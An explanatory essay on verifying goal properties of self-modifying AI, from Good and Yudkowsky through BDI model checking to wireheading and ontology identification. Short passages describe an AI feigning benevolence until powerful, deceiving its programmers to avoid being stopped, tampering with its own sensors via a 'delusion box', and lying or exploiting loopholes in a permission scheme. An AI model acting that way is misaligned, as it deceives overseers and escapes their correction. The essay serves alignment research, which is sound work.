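# Specifying verifiable goal properties for self-modifying AI systems

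## Self-modification, goals and proof: the background

A self-modifying system is a computer system that can change the code, rules or weights (the numbers inside a trained neural network) that determine its later behaviour. If the system pursues a goal, a change may alter that goal, and the system may then improve itself towards something its designers never chose. Since the early 2000s, researchers have asked whether designers could rule this out by proof. The designers would need a goal predicate, which is a true-or-false statement about what a given system aims at. They would then have to prove the statement for the system they had built and for every version it might turn itself into.

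### A program that rewrites itself

A simple example of a self-modifying program is one that controls an electric heater. Every minute it reads a thermometer and follows a rule that switches the heater on if the temperature is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Another part of the program scores each week, adding a point for every hour the room stayed between 19 and 21 degrees and subtracting a point for every kilowatt-hour used. At the end of the week, a third part writes variants of the heating rule, estimates the score each would have earned, and replaces the old rule with the highest-scoring variant. This might change the threshold from 20 degrees to 19.4. The program before the replacement is called the predecessor, and the program after it is called the successor.

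The score is a very simple utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome or history a number, higher for what the agent prefers. (An "agent" is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.) As long as the third part can edit only the heating rule, the utility function stays as the programmer wrote it. But if the third part can edit any line of the program, one careless edit could turn the minus sign in the score into a plus. The program would still run without a fault, but the next search would favour whichever heating rule burns the most electricity. The weekly search will usually repair a mistake in the heating rule, but no later search would restore the minus sign, because every later search would use the new score.

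### Specifications and computer-checked proofs

A specification is the exact statement against which someone checks a system. For the heater, it might be that the heater is off whenever the thermometer shows more than 25 degrees. The owner wanted a room that does not overheat, but if the thermometer hangs beside a draughty window, the program can meet the specification while the room overheats. This difference between what a specification requires and what its authors wanted is called the specification gap.

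A tester would try the program at 26, 30 and 40 degrees, but a proof covers every reading. Suppose the heating rule is "if the reading is below *t*, switch on; otherwise switch off", and the weekly search can change *t* to any number up to 25. If the reading is above 25, it is also above *t*, so the condition "below *t*" is false and the program switches the heater off. This argument holds for infinitely many readings and for every successor that differs from the original only in *t*, including successors that nobody has yet seen.

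Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, usually with a computer checking each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a process in which a human or a machine writes the proof in a formal language, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so the writer need not be trusted. This makes the method attractive for self-modification. An AI could submit each proposed rewrite with a proof that the successor still meets the specification, and a checker much simpler than the AI could block any rewrite whose proof fails.

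### Where the problem came from

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same. If Good was right, whatever aim people give the first machine has to survive a long series of redesigns in which people play little part.

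The research programme that took up this difficulty got its name from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study of nearly book length. It used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected such systems to improve themselves quickly past the human level. He concluded that designers must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since self-improvement would remove both, and that they should assume nobody can restrain it by force. Safety would then depend mostly on the AI's goals.

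In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published by Oxford University Press in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that being able to change its goal does not give an AI a motive to change it. He was answering the many people who thought it hopeless to constrain a powerful enough AI because, they said, it could edit its code and delete any constraint. His argument does not cover an AI that tries to keep its goal while rewriting itself but makes a mistake, and he proposed proof to address that case.

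In 2001 the institute had used "Friendly" to refer to outward behaviour. By 2010 its stated aim concerned motivations. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wanted AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The aim changed because of what they thought anyone could guarantee. They reasoned that the outcome of an agent's dealings with the world depends on the world, but the agent's code runs on a computer chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic. A strong guarantee about what the agent is trying to do, and about how it rewrites itself, might therefore be possible. They illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose search for winning positions an inspector could find in the program without knowing who would win. As a theoretical starting point they named Jürgen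 Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

### Why testing seemed insufficient

Engineers usually gain confidence in software by running it on many cases and counting the failures, but the results may not hold outside the test conditions. In a perhaps apocryphal story told by machine-learning researchers, developers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks using half of their 200 photographs. It classified the other half perfectly but did no better than chance in the army's own trials. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the developers' pictures of tanks came from cloudy days and those of empty forest from sunny ones. A self-improving AI would move much further from its test conditions, since after enough rewrites it would have abilities that no version had during testing. Yudkowsky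 and colleagues also argued that an AI with harmful goals might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it could achieve those goals. Safe and unsafe systems would then both produce good test results.

Suppose all the same that tests are honest and representative. There remains the number of changes. During self-modification, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote, an AI may have to make a million code changes one after the other without any of them being catastrophic. Let *p* be the chance that a single change damages the goal, and suppose that the chances are independent, so that the result of one change tells us nothing about the next. The chance that *n* changes in a row all leave the goal intact is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. With a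 million changes:

| Chance of error in each change | Chance of no error in a million changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent in most kinds of engineering, but here it makes the system more likely to lose its goal than keep it. A rate of one in a billion would be low enough, but it is very hard to establish by testing. To be 95% confident that errors are rarer than that, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure, and each trial has to resemble the changes the system will actually make.

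The calculation's assumptions are open to dispute. Nobody has measured how many changes a self-improving AI would need; the million is an illustration. Many errors would also be harmless or temporary. As Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out, an agent that adopts a bad tactic or a false belief can notice the failure and try again. The figures therefore apply only to changes that affect the goal, where the heater's lost minus sign shows why recovery is unlikely. Even then, a single error need not be final if people can inspect each successor and return to its predecessor. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all errors came from one shared flaw, and there were a 1% chance that the flaw existed, the risk would be at most 1%, whether the system made ten changes or a million.

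### What a proof changes

Yudkowsky's case for proof rests on that last distinction. In a September 2005 mailing-list message, reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), he explained what he meant by provably correct rewrites. He argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure." He did not claim that proof brings certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

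The reason is that a valid rule of logic always derives true statements from true statements. If the axioms are true and every step follows a valid rule, every conclusion is true, however long the proof. In the formula above, *p* is then zero for every step, and (1 − 0)^*n* is 1 for any *n*. The remaining risks are outside the chain of steps: a false axiom, a bug in the checker, or a specification that omits something important. The system takes each of these risks once for all its rewrites together. Hardware is a partial exception because an electrical fault can affect any step, but rerunning the checker on other machines can make that risk as small as desired.

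None of this applies to a proof that only people have read. MIRI's article mentions a digital signature scheme that cryptographers published in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. The proof contained an error, and two years later another group showed how to break the scheme. A human reader has some chance of overlooking a mistake on each page, so the chance of missing at least one again grows with the length of an informal proof.

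Yudkowsky's model for doing better was the verification of computer chips. A manufacturer cannot send out a patch for a finished chip, and mistakes are costly. Intel took a $475 million write-off after a division fault in its Pentium processor became public in 1994. As Yudkowsky described the practice in 2006, neither people nor programs could verify a chip of 155 million transistors alone. Programs that searched for proofs faced a number of possibilities that grew exponentially with each step. Mathematicians could solve far harder problems but made mistakes. So a human engineer chose the next lemma (an intermediate result needed for the theorem), a theorem-proving program filled in a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checked every step. He suggested that an AI might one day combine both abilities, inventing large changes to its own design and verifying them with extreme reliability.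 He called this one way in which an AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications, but he did not work it out in the chapter. Machines can now write formal proofs without a person choosing the lemmas.

The comparison with chip design supports formal verification as a method more than it supports applying it to AI goals. A chip designer can define multiplication precisely enough to verify a multiplier, but nobody has a comparable definition of a benevolent goal. MIRI conceded in 2013 that friendliness looked much harder to specify than security or safety, because so much of it is philosophy. The article also allowed that engineers might never verify a whole AI, and might design only its top layer of control so that proofs about it are feasible. It still summarized the institute's position as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that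 without proof it definitely would not. The quotation fairly describes what proofs offer, but the claim about unproven systems goes further than the arithmetic, which rules out only methods whose errors are independent, frequent and beyond repair.

### Three questions

A designer who wants to use proof this way has to answer three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Somebody has to choose the goal predicate and state it exactly. Yudkowsky's chapter uses "philosophical failure" to mean building the wrong thing, so that even complete success would help nobody. Proving a badly chosen property is a failure of this kind, even if the proof is flawless.

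*Does the system have the property now?* The designers may have chosen a good property but built a system that lacks it. The chapter calls this "technical failure", meaning that the code does not work the way its programmers think it does. An inspector can find and read the heater's utility function, but when a system's behaviour comes from billions of trained weights, there may be no line of code that states its goal. It is then unclear what a proof would be about.

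To show that a system's successors will also have a property, the designer needs something like a proof by mathematical induction, which shows that a statement holds for every whole number by proving it for the first number and proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. If the original system has property P, and any system with P builds only successors with P, then every system in the series has P, however long the series is. If the second condition holds only with high probability at each step, the table above applies again. The second condition is hard to meet because a system must reason about a successor that may be more capable than itself, run on different code, use different concepts and include a different proof checker.

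## What a goal predicate can be about: outcomes, actions or aims

Before designers can write a goal predicate, they have to decide whether it should be about outcomes, actions or aims. For a chess program, they might try to prove an outcome predicate, such as that the program wins every game. They might instead try to prove an action predicate, such as that it moves its queen to h5 in a certain position, or an aim predicate, such as that it always picks the move it estimates most likely to win. The aim predicate can be true even if the program loses.

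### What an inspector can find in a chess program

No chess program wins every game. If one did, two copies of it could play each other, and both would have to win. The designers could try to prove a weaker outcome, such as beating one particular opponent, but the proof would then need the opponent's code as well as the program's.

An inspector can learn what the program does in a single position by running it, provided it makes no random choices. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, so nobody can do this for all of them, and an inspector with a complete list of moves would still have to know which ones were good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have stored a move for every position. If they had stored the moves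 they themselves thought good, the machine would have played no better than they did. To build a player stronger than themselves, they had to give up predicting its moves, but they could still be confident that those moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

An aim predicate requires neither an opponent nor a list of moves. Suppose the program goes through the legal moves one at a time, estimates the chance of winning after each, and stores the move with the highest estimate so far. After one move, the stored move has the highest estimate because it is the only one considered. If the stored move has the highest estimate of the first *k* moves, and the program replaces it exactly when move *k* + 1 has a higher estimate, then the stored move has the highest estimate of the first *k* + 1. The program therefore plays the move with the highest estimate of all. An inspector can check this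 for every position at once by reading a few lines of code, without knowing whether the estimates are accurate. If the programmer had written "lower" instead of "higher", the inspector could see from the same lines that the program aims to lose. Yudkowsky and colleagues had this kind of inspection in mind when they used Deep Blue as their example.

The inspector also needs a reason to call the number an estimate of *winning*. In chess, the inspector can use the rules to check that the number is 1 when the program has delivered checkmate and 0 when it has been checkmated. Outside games, it is much harder to say what a number in a program refers to. No method can answer such questions for every possible program, but programmers can write a particular program so that an inspector can answer them.

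### Writing the aim as a formula

Let *b* be a belief state, meaning everything that the agent currently takes to be true or likely. For each available action *a*, the belief state assigns a probability P_b(*o* | *a*) to each outcome *o* that might follow. Let *u* be a utility function. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

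EU_b(*a*) = Σ_o P_b(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

If π(*b*) is the action that the agent's program chooses in belief state *b*, the aim predicate is:

for every *b* and every available *a*, EU_b(π(*b*)) ≥ EU_b(*a*)

In words, whatever the agent believes, no other action has a higher expected utility by its own lights than the one it chooses.

The designers have to state *u* exactly, because everyday descriptions of a goal leave too much open. Suppose one chess move offers a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, while another offers a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of a draw. If *u* is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, the moves have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the program chooses the first. If a draw counts as 0.5, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.7, and it chooses the second. Most people would describe both programs as trying to win. The designers also have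 to state *u* in advance. If the predicate required only that *some* utility function fit the program, every program would satisfy it, since a function that gives every outcome the same number makes every action a best action.

Real programs rarely find the exact maximum, so designers can instead require that the chosen action be within a small amount ε of the best.

### Knowing the aim without predicting the actions

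The formula applies to beliefs and actions through the words "for every" and names no particular ones. This makes the predicate an abstract property. People can know that a system has this property even though nobody can predict what the system will do next.

Designers of a self-improving AI need properties of this kind because, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts it, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's chess moves, for example, could play at least as well by copying them. Yampolskiy (2019) presents the impossibility of consistently predicting a smarter system's specific actions as a formal result. The outcome can still be predictable. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example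 of Stockfish 17, a chess program whose moves people cannot foresee even though they can easily foresee that it will beat them.

The Arbital entry concludes that an agent must approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, think or do. Running the successor in advance shows only what it does with the inputs the tester thought of, and its real inputs aren't known yet. A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper. That is true given enough time, and the principle covers only prediction without a machine's help, but it is of little use to someone who has to approve a successor before its inputs are known.

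A person can predict the outcome of a process without knowing its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident of arriving. He says this confidence requires that the friend want him to catch the flight, plan well enough to get there, and know the city. He calls knowledge of the city an "extremely abstract property" because he can attribute it to his friend without knowing any of the streets himself. An aim predicate corresponds to the friend's wish, together with a guarantee that the friend acts on it. It does not include knowledge of the city, so it does not guarantee arrival.

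Vinge's principle rules out a complete forecast of a cleverer system's actions, but a designer can still prove some action predicates about such a system, such as that a controller keeps a heater off above 25 degrees. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a different reason why rules about actions are not enough for a general-purpose AI. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, and no short description of the actions covers them all. Good behaviour in unforeseen situations is similar, so its specification has to mention consequences, for example by requiring actions whose consequences do not harm people. A system can meet such a requirement by design only if it works out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster, for example, cannot do because nothing in it represents what will happen to the bread.

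### An agent with the right aim and false beliefs

Suppose an agent that dispenses drugs in a hospital has a utility of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. It believes the patient has a 95% chance of recovery with the drug in front of it and a 60% chance without, so it gives the drug. But the supplier mislabeled the bottle, and the patient dies of poisoning. The agent still satisfied the aim predicate, which requires the best choice in each belief state, including false ones.

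The error could also be systematic, rather than a single wrong label. If a fault makes the agent mistake every poison for a medicine and every medicine for a poison, it will behave exactly like an agent that has accurate beliefs and wants patients to die, so verifying its aim doesn't protect them. Self-modification could cause this by damaging the code that forms beliefs while leaving *u* untouched. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected an agent with a false belief to notice its failures and correct itself, but it can do so only if the code that detects failures still works.

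Designers can add a second predicate that requires the agent to revise its beliefs according to the evidence and the laws of probability. This would exclude the systematic fault but not the wrong label, because in that case the evidence itself was misleading. The guarantee that Yudkowsky and colleagues thought possible therefore covers only what an agent is trying to do "given its knowledge".

### Hibbard's objection

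A proof about aims seems to avoid the uncertainty of the outside world. Bill Hibbard, in *Open Source AI*, argued that it does not. He was commenting on a 2006 debate on the blog of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. By Hibbard's account, Legg produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard's answer to Yudkowsky has three premises:

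1. An AI's intentions exist only through some physical implementation, such as electrical charges in a memory chip.
2. An AI that keeps a constraint on its intentions therefore keeps a constraint on part of the physical world.
3. Nobody can prove that the AI will achieve a constraint on the physical world.

If all three are true, nobody can prove that the AI will maintain a constraint on its intentions.

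Intentions do need hardware, so the dispute is over whether any physical constraint can be proved. Legg's argument is weak support for the view that none can. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a blog post sceptical of provable friendliness, concedes that Legg's sketch of a proof turned out not to be solid. A commenter there added that a safety proof can assume what an AI is able to achieve, rather than establish it, and show that a system with that power would be safe.

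Hibbard's conclusion still holds without Legg's argument, however, if "prove" means mathematical certainty about a physical object. By this standard, nobody can prove that a pocket calculator will add correctly, because no proof can rule out its chip overheating. Engineers instead prove that the predicate holds if the machine executes the program as written. They need empirical evidence that the machine does so.

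Yudkowsky and colleagues' remark that a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic is best read as a claim about how good this evidence can be. They gave no fault rates, but a calculation shows how well engineers can protect against random faults. Suppose a machine stores its utility function in memory so poor that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption every second. If the machine keeps three copies, compares them each second and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two, it loses the function only when two copies fail in the same second. The chance of that is about 3 × 10^−12 per second, or one in 10,000 per year. With five copies, three must fail together, and the chance falls to about one in three billion per year. No similar method can protect the dispensing agent's patient, because nobody can restore a person from a copy. The inside of a computer is therefore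 easier to make predictable than the world around it, and Yudkowsky's reply is strong against random faults.

This argument is weaker against interference, because the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and an intruder who can overwrite one may be able to overwrite all five. The AI's own actions may also affect its hardware, for example if it orders new machines or angers someone with access to the old ones. Proving that the program has the right aim does not prove that it will keep controlling the machine. Hibbard's wording also concerns an AI that evolves "indefinitely into the future", and over unlimited time any fixed yearly risk, however small, adds up to near certainty.

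Hibbard recommended publishing the design so that many people could search it for flaws. He did not conclude that proofs are worthless. Even if someone found a proof of friendliness, he wrote, outsiders could look for errors in it and check that the real design meets the conditions the proof assumes. Those conditions are the part of a proof that his objection challenges.

### Verifying what a machine chooses, given what it believes

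Engineers have proved predicates of this sort for working software. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) verifies the choices a system makes given its beliefs, but not the effects of those choices. It replaces the usual safety property, □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), with □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening).

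This works because the agents are BDI agents (for beliefs, desires and intentions), which keep explicit lists of their beliefs and goals, along with plans that determine how they act on them. "The agent believes *f*" means exactly that *f* follows from the entries in its belief list, and "the agent has the goal *f*" means that *f* is in its goal list. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, can check both at each step.

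One of their agents controlled a satellite in low Earth orbit that had to take up a position in a formation. The satellite had thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, and could switch lines if one broke. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the agent's requests for a route succeed, the agent will eventually believe either that the satellite is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. They did not model the satellite's physical surroundings. Whenever the agent acted, the checker tried every combination of reports the agent might receive next from a fixed list, including a report of a fault in any thruster. The check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour and 19 minutes on a laptop. A simpler check without thruster failures covered 33 states in ten seconds.

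The work also exposed errors that simulation and physical tests had missed. In one case, the agent had no suitable plan for another fault report from a thruster it had already repaired.

Adding assumptions about the world turns a result about beliefs into a result about outcomes. For a simulated rescue robot on a three-by-three grid, Dennis and colleagues first proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then proved that the robot finds the trapped person, assuming that its sensors and motors work and the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time. These assumptions are all explicit, whereas a detailed simulation of the world might have hidden them in code.

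Their cruise-control agent shows what happens when such an assumption is false. They proved that the car accelerates only if the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, and assumed that another component calculates "safe" correctly. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. If a faulty sensor reports 20 metres per second, the calculated distance is only 33 metres. With a stationary car 50 metres ahead, the agent believes it is safe, accelerates and crashes without violating the property.

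The method has other limits. Dennis and colleagues did not check the satellites against corrupted messages or malicious agents, and this kind of interference is also a problem for the reply to Hibbard. A neural network has no list of goals for a model checker to read. The agents also did not rewrite themselves, although Dennis and colleagues suggested that a future agent might use such techniques internally to test each new plan against its safety constraints. Engineers still recommend BDI agents for dangerous environments. One reason, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), is that the model checker examines the actual code the agent will run, and does so beforehand, so the check does not slow the agent down.

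### Are some goals harder to verify than others?

Participants in early discussions of Friendly AI disagreed about whether a simple goal, such as getting a button pressed, would be much easier to verify than a complicated one. One view was that all precisely specified goals are about equally hard to verify. On this view, benevolence is hard to specify, but proving that an AI pursues it would be about as hard as for any other specified goal.

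The proof about the chess program supports this, because it showed that the program picks the move with the highest number without relying on what the number measured. The same proof would work for a program that tries to lose as slowly as possible. It requires only that the code for choosing be separate from the code for scoring. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes agents resembling AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, as having this separation, so any planner works with any utility function as long as their inputs and outputs fit together.

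Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021) give computer-checked proofs of this general form in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend on its actions, and collects rewards. They prove results about two standard methods, policy iteration and value iteration. For any finite process of this kind, whatever its rewards, policy iteration finds the best possible way of acting, and value iteration comes within any chosen ε of it.

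Value iteration keeps a table that estimates the future reward obtainable from each state. In each round it recalculates every entry as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted later reward. In the version in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), it stops once no entry changes by as much as ε(1 − λ)/(2λ), where λ is the discount applied to rewards one step later. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.0056. This formula does not include the rewards, which can affect how many rounds the method needs but do not change the guarantee. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends such proofs to larger processes, whose states combine many variables, and includes a verified program fast enough for practical use.

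However, verifying one precise property can take about twice as long as verifying another of similar length. A model checker explores states instead of proving a general theorem, and the number of states depends on the property. Dennis and colleagues checked two properties of the lead agent, a program that assigns the satellites their positions, and used the same inputs for both. The tool explored 1,892 states in 30 minutes to show that the agent would eventually believe the group had formed a square. It needed 3,333 states and 65 minutes to show that whenever the agent believed the group was in a square, it would later believe the group was in a line. These were properties of one agent, not rival goals.

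Goals can also look simpler than they are. One proposal for reducing complicated goals to simple ones used two AIs. The first would judge proposed actions by a complicated utility function and would be unable to modify itself. The second could modify itself, but its only goal would be to ask the first for permission before every action and never to alter the first one's behaviour. Verifying this short goal would then achieve most of what verifying the complicated one would. Critics answered that the second AI must also not lie about its plans, persuade the first to change, or find a loophole in the definition of "alter", and a goal that states all of this precisely is no longer short.

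For self-modifying systems, the claim of equal difficulty depends most on whether the goal and the planner stay separate. Even an agent that tries to keep its utility function *u* may find a faster design that merges the two, for example by storing the choices that score highest under *u* in common situations. A theorem about planners that evaluate *u* does not cover such a successor, so someone would have to prove that its stored choices agree with *u*. The difficulty of that proof depends on what *u* contains.

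## Tying the terms of a goal to the world

A proof that a planner maximises *u* is useful only if *u* measures what the designers care about. In chess, an inspector could check this against the rules of the game, but there is no equivalent rule book for an AI that acts in the physical world. The AI's model of what the world is made of may also change as it learns.

Yudkowsky (2015) posed a test problem for this in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, which is to describe a program that, given vast computing power, would create as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a short physical definition, so nobody has to first settle what is good for people. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon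 atoms spend bonded in this way. In the simplest version, the agent runs on a computer separate from the rest of the world, so it does not have to reason about itself.

The definition has small flaws. It counts lonsdaleite, a hexagonal crystal of carbon, and leaves out the atoms on a diamond's surface, which have fewer than four carbon neighbours. An agent that maximised the amount of material that fits it would still make a great deal of something very like diamond. The harder problem is that the definition is in English, and the program needs it as a function of something it can compute.

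### Utility over observations

A program can most easily compute with its own input. For example, if the agent has a camera, *u* could be the number of diamonds that an image-recognition program finds in the picture. This is attractive for self-modifying systems because, as *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out, the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent changes its theory of the world. The ideal agent AIXI has a utility function of this kind, which adds up the rewards that arrive on an input channel.

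However, the agent can score highly by holding a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this behaviour with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends a command to the world and a small program *d* to the box. The world produces an observation *o*, but the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first, *d* passes everything through unchanged.

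Consider an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever, it expects at least *p* per step. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would always pay 1. The box is the better choice once

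*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

For *r* = 0.8 the threshold is 0.83, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become more confident than that.

An agent that wants to reach a goal quickly will use the box at a lower value of *p*. Suppose its goal is to see a picture of a warehouse full of diamonds, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the box can produce the picture in 5 steps and filling a real warehouse takes 15, the agent uses the box once *p* exceeds 2^(5−15), or about 0.1%. By similar reasoning, an agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly will use the box to feed itself predictable ones. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau examined, only the one that seeks observations it cannot predict avoids constant use of the box, and that agent has no interest in making diamonds. Ring and Orseau gave arguments for these results, not complete proofs.

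The agent with the box satisfies the aim predicate, since it chooses the action with the highest expected *u*. Requiring a proof before each rewrite would not help either, because a Gödel machine could use the box, as Ring and Orseau note.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that penalising an agent for seizing its inputs only gives it a reason to deceive its programmers until they can no longer stop it. They concluded that the agent's score has to depend on what happens in the environment. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents the true utility of state *s* as *u*\*(*s*) and the utility the agent observes as *d*_s(*u*\*(*s*)), where *d*_s is any distortion present in that state. The designers want *u*\*(*s*) to be large, but the agent can raise *d*_s(*u*\*(*s*)) by changing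 the distortion.

### Utility over a fixed world model

Designers could instead write *u* over the states of a world model, the agent's mathematical description of how the world behaves. The wiki entry *ontology identification* gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis their agent can consider is a simulation of indivisible atoms. The simulation stores each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it, and *u* counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent can no longer raise *u* by holding up a photograph of a diamond, because the simulation would contain a photograph and no diamond.

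Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Nobody knows what it would do as a result, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our world.

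Allowing the agent to consider quantum universes does not help if *u* stays the same. A universe without type-6 objects scores 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent ignores it when choosing. As *ontology identification* points out, an agent behaves the same way whether it gives a universe no probability or is indifferent to everything in it.

Programmers today would start from quantum fields, but physicists have known about these for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A practical agent would probably run into the problem sooner, even without new physics. It could not represent an aeroplane atom by atom, so it would model it with wings for aerodynamics and with atoms for chemistry. Finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds could by itself break the link with *u*. A fixed model is safe only when the designers know all the rules beforehand, as they do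 in chess.

### Utility over a model the agent learns

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that designers write the utility function before the agent has a model and attach it to the model afterwards. The agent first learns a model from its history *h* of actions and observations. It picks the program *q* that maximises

P(*h* | *q*) · ρ(*q*)

where P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(*q*) is a prior probability, higher for shorter programs. Next, the agent searches *q* for a structure that matches a specification from the designers, such as a description of a person and of good health. The model also has internal states that the agent cannot see. Writing *z* for a possible history of those states, the agent scores its own history by the average

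*u*(*h*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

where *u*_q is the utility function once the agent has attached it to *q*.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to a lamp that is either on or off. The world sets the lamp at random every fourth step and leaves it unchanged in between. The agent sees the lamp through a camera, guesses at each step whether the lamp will be on at the next, and scores 1 for a correct guess. It can also replace the camera's picture with one of its own, which is a simple delusion box. When it does this briefly and then stops, the picture returns to its previous value, so something other than the picture must have stored that value. The agent therefore learns a model containing both a lamp and a picture. In that model, the designers' specification, "the environment variable that is observed", matches the lamp.

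With the camera, the agent can be right on the three steps when the lamp cannot change and half the time on the fourth, which averages 0.875. If it always supplies its own pictures, it can make every guess match the picture, but it has only an even chance of matching the lamp:

| A guess counts as correct if it matches | Average score with the camera | Average score with its own pictures |
|---|---|---|
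| the picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| the lamp in the learned model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that scores itself by the lamp therefore keeps the camera. In Hibbard's other example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent never observes. The agent can infer that this variable exists because its observations repeat in a seven-step cycle, and two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations. A diamond maximiser would also need to infer things it can't see, since most of the diamonds it made would be out of view.

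Hibbard showed this by example but did not prove it for a broad class of agents. The incentive to observe also lasts only while observing is useful. The agent with the lamp needs to look only once after each random change, and could watch its own pictures for the other three steps without doing any worse.

The specification may also match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this. To find diamond, *ontology identification* suggests searching the model for things with the right number and arrangement of parts, or for the causes of pictures of diamonds, although printers also cause such pictures.

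All this requires the agent to have a world model that can be searched. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the view that capable agents have one even if nobody programmed it, and recovers the environment's dynamics (how one state leads to another) from an agent's choices. But an inspector cannot learn from these dynamics where a neural network represents diamond, or whether it does.

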